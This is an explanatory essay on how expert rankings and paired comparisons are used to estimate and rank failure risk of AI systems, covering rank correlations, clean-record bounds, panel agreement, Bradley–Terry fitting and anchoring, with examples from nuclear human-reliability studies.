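# Expert judgement and observed failure rates in ranking AI systems by risk

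## Expert rankings, failure rates and what it means for them to agree

An expert ranking of risk orders systems, or the circumstances in which people operate them, from most to least likely to fail. Analysts produce it by questioning people who know the systems, often using paired comparisons, which ask which of two items is more likely to fail. They use such rankings where failures are too rare to count or have not happened yet. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that analysts have used expert judgement in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now also have too few failures to count, at least for the harms that worry them most.

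Suppose a developer has two AI systems, A and B. Neither has a serious incident on record, and the developer can afford to put stricter safeguards on only one of them this year. Such decisions involve a lot of money and possibly a lot of harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), risk assessments determine whether developers can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Assessors use them to prioritise risks and to judge whether a risk crosses a threshold that demands action. A ranking is enough for setting priorities, but assessors applying a threshold also need to know how large the risk is.

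### Rates, exposure and conditions

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of use that could have produced a failure, measured in, for example, hours of operation, user sessions or test runs. Three leaked passwords in a thousand sessions is a rate ten thousand times higher than three in ten million.

A failure rate also depends on the unit of exposure. Drug-safety analysts use one probability calculation when they count patients and another when they count patient-years, as *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* explains. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an AI example from the document that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model. Testers gave the model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each, 1,640 in all. On four of the prompts, or 1.2%, the model produced a response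 that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, but the testers reported only how many prompts went wrong, so an outside reader cannot work out the rate per response.

Multiplying a failure rate by the expected exposure gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to language models and finds that models with comparable benchmark scores may differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures at deployment scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployment involves billions of queries a day. If a model fails once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries will show no failures 99.9% of the time, but a billion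 queries will still produce about a thousand failures.

A condition is a set of circumstances in which a system operates, such as its users, tools and safeguards, that may make failure more or less likely. The same change in conditions can affect systems differently, so a ranking that holds under one condition may not hold under another. In the stress tests just mentioned, raising the sampling temperature (the setting for how random a model's output is) noticeably lowered the failure probability of one model, GPT-OSS 20B, but barely changed that of three others. Many published comparisons don't account for this. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, and concluded that many claims about which system is safer rest on success rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

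Some of the failures at issue are intentional harms. Misuse risk is the probability and severity of harm from people who use an AI system to cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates misuse from malfunctions and from systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarises the report's misuse category as intentional use to cause harm or for criminal purposes.

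Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, and the threshold depends on the definition. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 sets it at events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm. If a search engine would have helped an attacker just as much, the uplift is zero, however many harmful questions the system answers. Measuring uplift therefore requires a baseline of what the person could do without the system, and Jackson and colleagues expect baselines to become harder to find as AI use becomes more common in ordinary attacks.

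### What a clean record leaves open

Let system A complete 3,000 test sessions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of a clean run of n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound, an evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For A this is 3/3,000, so the clean record is still compatible with one failure in 1,000 sessions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that no trial participant suffered.

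If B has a clean record of 300 sessions, its bound is 1 in 100. That is ten times A's bound, but only because A had a longer test. B's true failure rate could be far below A's with both records unchanged, so the higher bound doesn't show that B is riskier.

Kaur applied this to the public prompt sets that laboratories use to test language models. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A clean run, with no failures, puts an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on the failure rate, and a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would produce such a run 59% of the time. Kaur also computed how far a clean run should shift belief between two candidate failure rates. If the candidates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it multiplies the odds on the higher rate by only 0.77. If they are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it divides those odds by about 14. A clean run is therefore decent evidence about common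 failures but poor evidence about rare ones, which we hope include the catastrophic failures.

Even the bound of 3/n is optimistic in most real tests, because it assumes independent trials. Test writers tend to produce prompts in families from a few templates, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle the rest. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ the correlation inside it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 sessions would then be worth about 880, and the bound would rise to roughly 1 in 300. (Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation only.)

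The bound also covers only the kind of use the testers sampled. If real users behave differently, a test with no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment unless someone can justify a link between the test results and deployment. The bound is further limited to failures the testers could detect, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was when they see a report of zero events.

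A developer who checks the bound after every session, and stops testing once it seems low enough, can no longer rely on a calculation for a fixed number of sessions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. This bound applies to the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure not yet seen, rather than to the overall failure rate, on the reasoning that a developer can fix or plan for the known kinds.

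A test that finds no failures can sometimes still help estimate risk. Jones and colleagues estimated how probable a harmful answer to each query was, even when the model had not given one, and extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse forecasts. This method could separate two systems that both showed no failures in testing, provided the tester can specify the harmful output in advance and measure its probability. When a harm depends on an attacker, a target and several months of work outside the model, testers have no comparable quantity to sample, so they have to rely on expert judgement.

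### Measuring how closely two orders agree

An expert ranking can be tested by comparing it with a ranking of the same items by their observed failures in tests or use. A rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when one is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical, and values near 0 mean little or no relation.

Kendall's tau works by counting pairs. A pair of items is concordant if both orders put the same item first, and discordant if they do not. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, n items and no ties,

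τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Spearman's rho works with d, the difference between an item's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

Let three more systems join A and B, and let the experts get one adjacent pair the wrong way round.

| System | Expert rank | Observed rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Five items make ten pairs. Nine are concordant and one (B and C) is discordant, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because the same mistake gives different values of tau and rho, a reader who compares one study's tau with another's rho could wrongly conclude that one group of experts did better.

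The list is also very short. Five of the 120 possible orders have a tau of 0.8 or higher, so a random guess would do this well about once in 24 attempts. Neither coefficient depends on where in the list an adjacent swap falls. If the experts had swapped A and B instead, they would still have scored 0.8 and 0.9, but the developer with money for one set of safeguards would have spent it on the wrong system.

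### Agreement, order and magnitude

People who say that experts "got the risk right" may mean any of three different things: that the experts agreed with one another, ranked the items in the right order, or estimated the size of the risk correctly.

Suppose five systems have true failure rates of 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1%, and the experts estimate 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.02% and 0.01%. The experts rank the systems perfectly, so tau and rho are both 1. They also get the ratios between systems right, but every estimate is ten times too low. This error doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which system to safeguard first. However, a regulator who requires safeguards at failure rates of 0.5% or higher should act on three of the five systems, but would act on none if they relied on the experts' estimates. Over a million sessions, the worst system would fail about 20,000 times, while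 the experts' estimate implies 2,000.

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures agreement among the experts. It runs from 0 (no common tendency) to 1 (everyone gives the same order) and doesn't use observed failures. Ten experts who trained on the same material could reach a W of 1 even if the systems' failure rates later turned out to be in exactly the reverse order, for a tau of −1.

Jackson and colleagues make a related point about risk models, the calculations that turn evidence on an AI system into estimates of harm. They count it as a positive sign when two risk models rank the available countermeasures in the same order, even if their estimates of annual damage differ widely. It probably is, but the agreement is weaker evidence if both models draw on the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

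For catastrophic AI risk, agreement among experts is often all that anyone can measure. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues write that catastrophic AI events have not occurred and that near misses (events that could have led to serious harm but did not) are poorly documented. Researchers may eventually use incidents to correct an expert ranking, but until some occur, the ranking's order and magnitudes remain untested.

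### Noise in the observed order

Even when there are failures to count, the observed order is only an estimate of the true one. Suppose system A fails with a probability of 2% and system B with a probability of 1%, and we run each 100 times. On average A will fail twice and B once, but both counts vary from one set of runs to the next, approximately as Poisson variables (the standard model for counts of rare, independent events). A will show more failures than B in about 61% of such comparisons, the same number in 21%, and fewer in 18%.

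An expert who ranked A as the riskier system would always be correct, but the test results would contradict that expert in nearly one trial out of five. If ties are scored as zero, a flawless expert would average a tau of only about 0.42 over many such pairs. A middling rank correlation in a validation study can therefore come from too few recorded failures or from poor judgement, and readers cannot tell which from the coefficient alone.

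Increasing the number of runs to 1,000 each makes the observed order much more reliable, and it is then right about 96% of the time. The order is less reliable when failures are rarer. If the failure probabilities are 0.2% and 0.1% and each system is run 100 times, about three trials in four end in a tie, nearly always because neither system fails.

Showing which of two systems fails less often takes much more testing than showing that one system's failure rate is below a given limit. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% needs about 3,679 prompts for each system, but the largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's analysis has 2,100.

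Researchers can detect smaller differences between failure rates when a test is easy to repeat many times. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two language models on one template of mathematics problems, with an evaluation size of one million. A program can mark mathematics answers, but an uplift study needs recruited participants, so a million runs would be impractical.

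## How experts' comparisons are collected and checked

Much of the practice of turning expert opinion into failure estimates comes from nuclear power. In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted probabilities for operator errors, such as reading the wrong meter, but had no usable counts of those errors. It sponsored a manual, Seaver and Stillwell's *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (1983), and then a trial of two of the manual's methods. Comer, Seaver and colleagues reported the trial in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (1984).

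### Ways of asking

Besides paired comparisons, analysts can ask experts to rank the whole list or to rate each item on a scale, for example from one to seven. In direct numerical estimation, the expert states a probability, such as one chance in a thousand. In the indirect version, the expert says, for instance, that one error is five times as likely as another. If such ratios link all the items, analysts can calculate every probability from a single known one.

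In direct estimation, experts give the probability the analyst wants, but their experience, like a clean test record, is little help when that probability is small. An instructor who has watched 2,000 attempts at a task without an error can't tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, but still has to pick a number. In the 1984 trial, the 19 judges' estimates for one task ranged from 1 in 10 million, the bottom of the printed scale, to 1 in 5.

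Comer and colleagues combined such estimates by discarding outliers and, in effect, taking a geometric mean. For this task, the combined estimate of the error rate was 0.0001, with 95% confidence limits of 0.00002 and 0.0009. These limits describe how much the estimate would vary if similar panels repeated the exercise, so the true error rate could lie well outside them.

Comparisons avoid the number, at a price in time. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

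| Method | Answers needed for 20 items | Can the answers contradict one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | 190 choices | Yes |
| Ranking | 1 ordered list | No |
| Rating | 20 ratings | No |
| Direct estimation | 20 probabilities | No |
| Indirect estimation | 19 ratios | No |

Judges in the trial managed about 100 pairs in half an hour, or 35 direct estimates with upper and lower bounds. At that rate, comparing 20 items in pairs takes nearly an hour, while estimating them directly takes less than 20 minutes. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, which take about six hours. An analyst can reduce the number of pairs by choosing m of the n items as standards and comparing every item only with those, which leaves nm − m(m + 1)/2 pairs. For 20 items and 5 standards, that is 85 pairs instead of 190, although the analyst may need more experts to reach the same precision. Comer and colleagues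 recommend at least 10 to 12 experts for paired comparisons and at least 6 for direct estimation.

The 190 separate choices make guessing easier to detect than a ranking does, because an expert who is guessing has many chances to contradict themselves. A ranking cannot contain contradictions, even if the expert guessed.

### Contradictions in one expert's answers

Suppose an expert compares four systems in pairs and judges A riskier than B and C, B riskier than C and D, and C riskier than D. These five answers fit the order A, B, C, D, from most to least risky. But on the sixth pair, the expert judges D riskier than A. The expert has now judged A riskier than B, B riskier than D, and D riskier than A, which is a circular triad.

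Nobody needs to hunt for these triads by eye. In any three items without a contradiction, one item beats both of the others. An item that wins a comparisons is therefore the top item in a(a − 1)/2 consistent triads, and subtracting these from the total gives the number of circular ones:

c = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a(a − 1)/2.

Here A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each. Four items make four triads, of which 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 are consistent, so c = 2. (The other circular triad is A, C, D.)

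The coefficient of consistency, k, compares this count with the largest possible one:

k = 1 − c/c_max,

where c_max is (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n. With four items c_max is 2, so this expert scores k = 0 because of a single odd answer. If the odd answer had been that C is riskier than B, there would have been no circular triad at all, only a different order (A, C, B, D). The count finds contradictions, and a mistake that produces another tidy order passes unnoticed.

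We can judge whether a count is low by comparing it with what guessing would produce. Four items make six pairs, which allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of answers. Of these, 24 have no circular triad, 16 have one and 24 have two. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would therefore be perfectly consistent 37.5% of the time, so perfect consistency on four items can't distinguish an expert from someone guessing. The chance falls to 12% with five items and 2% with six, so six is the smallest number at which perfect consistency is significant at the usual 5% level.

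For longer lists, Kendall and Babington Smith's *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940) gives the number of circular triads to expect from random answers. Each triad has a one in four chance of being circular, so the average is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/24, with a variance of n(n − 1)(n − 2)/32. For 15 items, the average is about 114 and the standard deviation is about 9.

Comer and colleagues wrote that k has no exact significance test, suggested treating it like a correlation coefficient, and wrongly described k = 0 as the score of completely random answers. A k of 0 means the answers contain the maximum possible number of contradictions, while random answers over 15 items give a k of about 0.19 on average. In the worked example in their instructions, an expert who compares six tasks has a k of 0.375 and five circular triads, the same number that random answers would produce on average.

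This doesn't undermine their results, because their judges were far from random and followed some order, whatever their criterion. The mean k was 0.886 on a set of 15 tasks and 0.863 on a set of 20. The least consistent judge on the shorter set scored 0.671, or 46 circular triads, which is about seven standard deviations below the average for coin tossing.

It is less clear how to treat an inconsistent expert, but an analyst should check where the contradictions fall before discarding the expert's answers, because contradictions can also come from items that really are close. Comer and colleagues advise discarding the answers because, they say, such an expert usually misunderstood the task or knew too little. But their procedure doesn't allow "equally likely" as an answer, so an expert who rightly sees no difference between three systems has to guess on all three pairs, and one time in four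 the guesses will form a circle.

### Agreement across a panel

To compute a panel's coefficient of concordance, W, the analyst adds up the ranks that the experts gave each item. If the experts agree, some items collect very low totals and others very high ones, and if they don't, the totals bunch together. With m experts, n items, no ties, and S as the sum of squared differences between the totals and their average,

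W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)].

| System | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so S = 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35, and W = 420/540 = 0.78.

A Kendall's W of 0.78 is easier to interpret when converted into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of experts, which is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of experts. For this panel of three, the correlation is 0.67. The conversion matters most for small panels, because random rankings produce a higher W when there are fewer experts. The average W for random rankings is 1/m, which is 0.33 for three experts and 0.05 for nineteen.

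For more than seven items, m(n − 1)W approximately follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom if the experts rank at random. Comer and colleagues count a panel's agreement as adequate when W is statistically significant by this test. This is a very weak standard, because the test only rules out a panel with no common tendency at all. With 19 experts and 15 items, a W of 0.09 is enough, and the average correlation between two experts is then about 0.04.

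A panel with a W of 1 can still be wrong if its members share a source of error. Suppose system A fails three times as often as system B, but a much-reported incident has led every expert to overestimate B's rate tenfold. They will all judge B to be about three times as risky as A. A bigger panel wouldn't help, because averaging over m experts divides the variance of their independent errors by m but leaves the shared error unchanged.

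### The 1984 trial in nuclear control rooms

The 19 judges in the trial were certified instructors for boiling water reactors, with an average of about eleven years' experience. Comer and colleagues preferred instructors to current operators because instructors have watched many different people handle simulated accidents. All 19 came from General Physics, one of the two companies that ran the study, so they may share the same errors.

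The judges worked on 35 tasks: 15 broad control room duties and 20 specific slips with equipment and displays. Three of the slips involved reading the wrong meter in a group of similar ones. The panel's direct estimates of the probability of this error were at least in a sensible order: 0.001 if drawn lines showed how the meters related, 0.006 if the meters were grouped by function, and 0.01 if they had only labels.

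Every judge compared all pairs of tasks within each set, 105 pairs in one and 190 in the other, and then directly estimated probabilities for all 35 tasks. The comparisons came first because a judge who had already written down probabilities might have made the comparisons match them. Each judge got the pairs in a different random order.

The two methods agreed closely. The logarithms of the panel's estimates from each method had a correlation of 0.94 for the broad duties and 0.89 for the specific slips. This is weaker support than it seems, because the same people gave both sets of answers in one session. Averaging over the 19 judges also hid a good deal of disagreement. For each task, Comer and colleagues checked whether the judges who placed it relatively high by one method also did so by the other. The average correlation was only 0.56 for the duties and 0.36 for the slips, and it was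 substantially negative for one slip (failing to act on any of five alarms).

Agreement between judges was moderate, and higher for comparisons:

| | W, 15 broad duties | W, 20 specific slips |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparisons | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Direct estimates | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The average correlation between two judges was roughly 0.5 for comparisons and just under 0.4 for direct estimates. The judges also trusted their comparisons more. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement that the judgements were accurate) to 6, they gave their comparisons 2.1 and their direct estimates 3.1. They found the two methods about equally easy, with average ratings of 3.2 and 3.3. Comer and colleagues concluded that the two methods differed little in quality and that direct estimation was more practical.

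Comparisons alone cannot give the size of a probability, so the researchers had to fit them to a few anchors, tasks whose probabilities they took from another source. For the meters with drawn lines, the same comparisons gave an error probability of 0.00006 with two anchors from the judges' direct estimates and 0.002, more than 25 times as high, with two from a standard handbook. The order of the tasks did not change. Using four anchors from each source reduced the gap to a factor of less than four.

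That handbook, by Swain and Guttmann (1983), was also the main outside check. For the 20 slips, its logarithmic estimates correlated at 0.68 with the panel's direct estimates and at 0.57 with those from comparisons. (One passage in the main report gives the second figure as 0.40, but the tables in both volumes have 0.57.) Swain and Guttmann had relied heavily on their own judgement, so this check mostly compares experts with other experts.

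Hardly any of the estimates were compared with observed errors. Comer and colleagues state that they couldn't establish predictive validity because nobody knew the actual error rates. They did have estimates from simulator studies for four of the slips, and one of those was above the panel's upper bound.

The four simulator figures can be recovered from the constants in the researchers' conversion formulas:

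| Slip | Panel's direct estimate | Simulator estimate (recovered) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.006 |

Three of the panel's estimates are within a factor of about three, which is good for probabilities this small. The fourth is about twelve times too low. The paired comparisons ranked the slips 1, 2, 4, 3, and the simulator ranked them 1, 4, 2, 3. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, for a tau of 0.67. A random order of four items would do at least this well one time in six, so the agreement is only a hint that the judges knew something.

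### Weighting experts by known answers

The checks described so far don't test whether a panel's members know the true rates. Roger Cooke's method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), tests this with questions that the analyst can already answer and the experts can't look up. The method, called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on these calibration questions.

For each quantity, an expert states three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which the expert has in effect assigned probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst then counts the share s of true answers that fell into each range, and computes

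I = Σ s ln(s/p).

For a well-calibrated expert with N questions, 2N·I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.

If an expert answers 20 questions and the true answers fall into the four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, the shares match the stated probabilities, so I is 0 and the score is 1. An overconfident expert might get 5, 5, 5 and 5, with half of the true answers outside the middle two ranges, which should have held 90% of them. Then I is 0.51, 2N·I is 20.4, and the score is about 0.00014.

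Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so Cooke weights each expert by calibration multiplied by a second score for how concentrated their answers are. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. In the usual version, the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined panel scores best, which can leave one or two experts with all the weight.

Cooke and Goossens (2008) collected 45 applications in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* and reported that weighted panels usually did better than equally weighted ones. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, published the same year, Clemen objected that they had tested the panels on the same questions used to set the weights. When he left out one question at a time and predicted it using weights set by the others, he found no reliable advantage for the weighted panels. Cooke's side replied that this test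 is biased against weighting, because removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who did badly on it.

Colson and Cooke (2017) returned to the dispute with 33 newer studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. On the questions used to set the weights, panels weighted by performance scored higher than equally weighted panels in all but one study. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted panels scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The score was the product of calibration and informativeness, and the weighted panels were much more informative but somewhat less well calibrated. I think this is a real but qualified success, and a regulator who mainly fears being surprised might still prefer equal weights. More evaluations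 by people other than the method's inventor would also be useful.

Finding suitable questions is harder. They have to resemble the ones that matter, but where failures are rare, the questions with known answers tend to be about common failures. Skill at judging errors that happen once in a hundred attempts may not carry over to errors that happen once in a million.

The classical model also scores experts' estimates of quantities, while a ranking requires only the correct order. An analyst could adapt the method to paired comparisons by mixing in some pairs whose order is already known, without telling the experts which ones. With ten such pairs and no item in more than one of them, an expert who guessed would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time.

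## From comparisons to relative failure rates

When ten experts judge which of two systems is more likely to fail, the split in their answers seems to show how much the systems differ as well as which is riskier. A 5–5 split suggests that their failure rates are similar, and a 9–1 split suggests that they are very different. Engineers have a model that turns such splits into relative failure rates, which express each item's failure rate as a multiple of another's.

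### A race to the first failure

Suppose A and B have constant failure rates, h_A and h_B, so neither becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The chance that A is still working at time t is then e^(−h_A·t), and likewise for B. A fails first if it fails at some time t while B is still working. Adding up the chances of this over all times from zero onwards gives

P(A fails before B) = ∫ h_A e^(−h_A·t) e^(−h_B·t) dt = h_A / (h_A + h_B).

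If A fails three times as often as B, it will fail first in three races out of four.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952 as a general model of paired comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, every item has a score, and the ratio of two scores gives the odds that a judge picks one item over the other. Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* adapts the model to failures as the negative exponential lifetime model. The analyst asks each expert which of two items would fail sooner and interprets the scores as failure rates.

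The failure rates can change over time as long as their ratio stays the same. If A's rate is always three times B's, A wins three races out of four, even if both rates rise with age. The formula doesn't hold if the ratio changes. For example, if enough units of A have a manufacturing defect and fail in the first week, A could be the first to fail in most races even though its other units last for decades.

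More doubtfully, the model treats each expert's answer as if the expert had watched one A and one B and reported which failed first. In *Use of Expert Judgment in Risk Assessments Involving Complex State Spaces*, Mazzuchi makes the formula conditional on treating the experts as independent samples for each question.

### Fitting the rates

Let e experts compare every pair of items, and let N(i) be the number of times that an expert picked item i as the one to fail sooner. Mazzuchi, Linzey and Brunin (2007), in *A Paired Comparison Experiment for Gathering Expert Judgment*, give equations for the most likely rates, which we can rearrange as

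N(i) = Σ e·h_i / (h_i + h_j), with the sum over all other items j.

The right-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for item i. The fitted rates therefore make each item's predicted number of wins equal its observed number.

Suppose ten judges compare systems A, B and C.

| Pair | Judges' split | Split predicted by the fitted rates |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8–2 | 7.98–2.02 |
| A and C | 9–1 | 9.02–0.98 |
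| B and C | 7–3 | 6.98–3.02 |

A has 17 wins, B has 9 and C has 4. Doubling all three rates would leave every prediction unchanged, so the answers determine only the ratios. To find them, the analyst starts with all the rates at 1 and updates each in turn:

new h_i = (N(i)/e) / Σ 1/(h_i + h_j).

In the first round, A's rate becomes 1.7/(½ + ½) = 1.7. B's becomes 1.03 and C's 0.46, each calculated with the latest values for the others. The rates move further apart in later rounds until they settle at a ratio of about 9.2 : 2.3 : 1.

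These ratios look more precise than they are. Even if the model is right and the judges are independent, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 40 for the ratio of A to C. If the one judge who picked C over A had answered the other way, the ratio would have been about 18 instead of 9.2.

The equations use only the totals, so splits of 9–1, 8–2 and 8–2 would give the same rates, although they fit the model less well. Analysts check the fit with a separate test that compares the predicted and actual splits for each pair.

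### Adding an anchor

The analyst can convert the ratios into actual failure rates by using an anchor, a system whose failure rate is known. If C is known from its records to fail once in 1,000 sessions, B fails about 2.3 times in 1,000 and A about 9.2 times. In general, the analyst multiplies each relative rate by the anchor's known rate and divides by the anchor's relative rate.

Any error in the anchor carries over to all the other items. Suppose C's rate comes from three failures in 3,000 sessions. The 95% interval for the expected number of failures runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so C's true rate could be from 0.2 to 2.9 in 1,000, and A's estimate would range from about 2 to 27 in 1,000. This range doesn't include the uncertainty about the ratio of A's rate to C's.

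The experts also have to place the anchor correctly among the other items. If they overrate C tenfold relative to A and B, the estimates for A and B will be ten times too low, however good the data on C are.

### When the experts all agree

If all ten judges pick A over B, the fitting equation requires h_A/(h_A + h_B) to equal 1, which is impossible for any finite ratio of h_A to h_B. A ratio of 10 would produce a 10–0 split 39% of the time, a ratio of 100 would produce one 91% of the time, and a ratio of 1,000 would produce one 99% of the time. The fit keeps improving as the ratio grows, so there is no best estimate.

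The split gives a lower bound on the ratio. Ratios below about 2.9 would produce unanimity less than 5% of the time, so the analyst can reject them.

One unanimous pair in a longer list doesn't prevent the analyst from estimating the ratio between the two items if other comparisons link them. In the example above, a 10–0 split between A and C gave a ratio of 18, because some judges picked B over A and C over B. Mazzuchi and colleagues cite the mathematician Lester Ford's condition that the solution is unique unless the analyst can divide the items into two groups such that no expert picked an item in the first group over one in the second.

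Analysts can avoid the problem by leaving out items that are obviously safer or riskier than the rest, as Mazzuchi's slides recommend. They can also add a fraction of a vote to each side, but the estimate then depends on the fraction they choose. Adding half a vote turns 10–0 into 10.5–0.5, a ratio of 21, while adding a tenth of a vote gives a ratio of 101.

### Disagreement as a measure of distance

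The estimated ratio depends on how much the experts know as well as on how far apart the systems are. Ten experts who knew that A fails twice as often as B would all pick A, but the model gives a ratio of two only when the split is about 7–3. This weakness affects every split, not just unanimous ones.

Guessing, by contrast, moves the estimated ratio closer to 1. If half the panel guesses at random and the other half answers as the model assumes, a true ratio of 9 produces an average split of 7–3, which the model converts into a ratio of 2.3.

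Some differences are easy to see but small. Ten security experts might all agree that adding a second login page makes a system riskier, even if it raises the failure rate by only 5%. The same experts might split evenly over two unfamiliar systems whose failure rates differ a hundredfold. The scores are probably best treated as a ranking, with some extra information about which gaps the experts find obvious.

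Neslo and Cooke (2011) describe another way to analyse choices, using judgements of how good or bad different states of health are as an example. They fit a distribution of value scales to some of the choices and test it on the rest. Using a distribution allows for people who disagree because their scales differ. An analyst could do the same with judgements of failure, although the test would show only how well the method predicts experts' answers.

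### Calibrating with two anchors

The exponential model needs only one anchor because it assumes that the ratios are already correct. If the experts' answers have stretched or compressed all of them, a single anchor can't reveal it, but a second one can. The analyst fits a straight line,

log P = aS + b,

where P is a probability, S is an item's position on the experts' scale, and a and b are constants. Two anchors give two equations, which are just enough to find a and b.

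To apply this to the three systems, let S be the logarithm of each relative rate and P the failure probability. Using C alone as an anchor means assuming that a is 1. Suppose A's recorded failure rate is 3 in 1,000 sessions instead of the predicted 9.2. Then a is log 3/log 9.2, or about 0.5, and the estimate for B falls from 2.3 to 1.5 in 1,000. The systems stay in the same order, but the gaps between their rates shrink.

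The best-known use of such a line is the success likelihood index method, which Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984), in *SLIM-MAUD*, developed for errors by nuclear plant operators. Judges don't compare tasks directly. They list the factors that affect performance, weight each factor by its importance, and rate from 0 to 100 how good it is for the task in question. The index is the weighted sum of the ratings:

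| Factor | Weight | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | 0.50 | 70 | 35.0 |
| Training | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Time available | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Procedures | 0.10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Index | | | 46.5 |

In this example, one anchor task has an index of 80 and a failure probability of 0.001, and the other has an index of 20 and a failure probability of 0.01. P is the probability of success, so it is 0.999 for the first anchor and 0.99 for the second. The line through the anchors has a = 0.0000655 and b = −0.00567. At an index of 46.5, it gives a success probability of 0.994, or about six failures in 1,000 attempts.

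But at any index above about 87, this line gives a success probability greater than 1. Using the failure probability for P avoids this, but changes the answer at 46.5 from 6 failures in 1,000 to 3.6. The logarithm is almost a straight line for success probabilities near 1, so in Embrey and colleagues' version, equal steps along the scale change the failure probability by nearly equal amounts. If the logarithm of the failure probability is used instead, equal steps change it by equal ratios, which makes more sense for rates that vary by factors of ten.

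Embrey and colleagues tested the index on tasks with known error rates. In a pilot with six tasks, the index correlated at 0.98 with the log probability of success. In the main test, eight judges assessed 21 tasks, and the correlation with the log probability of failure was −0.47. (The method predicts a negative value here, since a higher index should mean fewer failures.) The researchers called this no better than chance, although by the usual test a correlation this strong would arise by chance only about 3% of the time with 21 tasks.

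They then gave every factor equal weight, and the correlation strengthened to −0.60. After they removed three tasks with inadequate descriptions, it reached −0.71. They made both changes after seeing the first result, so −0.71 may be too favourable. Even this correlation accounts for only half the variation in the log probabilities. Because time was short, the judges had set weights for three broad categories of task, and weights chosen for each task might have improved the predictions.

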